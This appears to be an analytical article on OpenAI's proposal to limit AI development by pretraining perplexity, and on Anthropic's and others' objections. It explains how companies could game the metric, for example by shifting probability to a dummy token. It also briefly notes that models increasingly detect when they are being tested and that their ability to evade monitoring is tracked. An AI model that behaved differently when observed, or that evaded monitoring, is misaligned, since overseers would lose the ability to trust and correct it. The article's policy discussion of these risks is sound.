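OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

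He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they said the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

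Perplexity is attractive because it lasts. Developers have tracked it for years while mastering one benchmark after another, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that it has held up remarkably well. It also needs no voters or weights. Someone still has to choose the text, though, and Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code. A model that predicts law reports very well might predict that code badly.

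Comparisons between companies are also difficult. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and Pachocki concedes it. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 900 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the models' log-perplexities are 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but the models would still differ in their training data.

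The most detailed reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he praised OpenAI for sharing its data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as a limit.

Its biggest weakness is that it misses reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index:

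| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A safety limit of 0.89 on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

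Kaplan's evidence against relying on a single number is itself a single number that depends on the choice of benchmarks, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for a different selection of tests to erase. Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and OpenAI has consistently proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. The two scientists therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI encouraged the simpler reading by calling perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

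The second drawback is that developers could easily game it. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law and argues that a company could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z.

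A less extreme trick would be enough. A company could multiply each of its model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining tenth to a meaningless token that never appears. The real tokens would stay in the same order, but the model's log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That would move a model from 0.76 to about 0.865 and hide roughly 70% of the progress since GPT-4. An auditor who could inspect the model would spot this at once. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens or a different training goal, because even an honest auditor might not know whether to call them gaming.

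The third drawback is reactivity. Kaplan predicts that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Nobody has tried such a limit, so the prediction is untested. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to IT之家, Anthropic's larger pretrained models have also scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, though Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

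Kaplan would instead track a model's general capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also favours outside auditors inside companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Together, these measures would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but also harder to turn into a clear rule, since companies would have to agree on what to do when one measure looked safe and another did not.

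Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still support a limit. They argue that a rule that doesn't cover reinforcement learning is incomplete, but could slow development and give companies a standard to improve on. They are more concerned that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. They would therefore restrict that research too and have a third party enforce the rules, though Pachocki doesn't say in his proposal who that would be.
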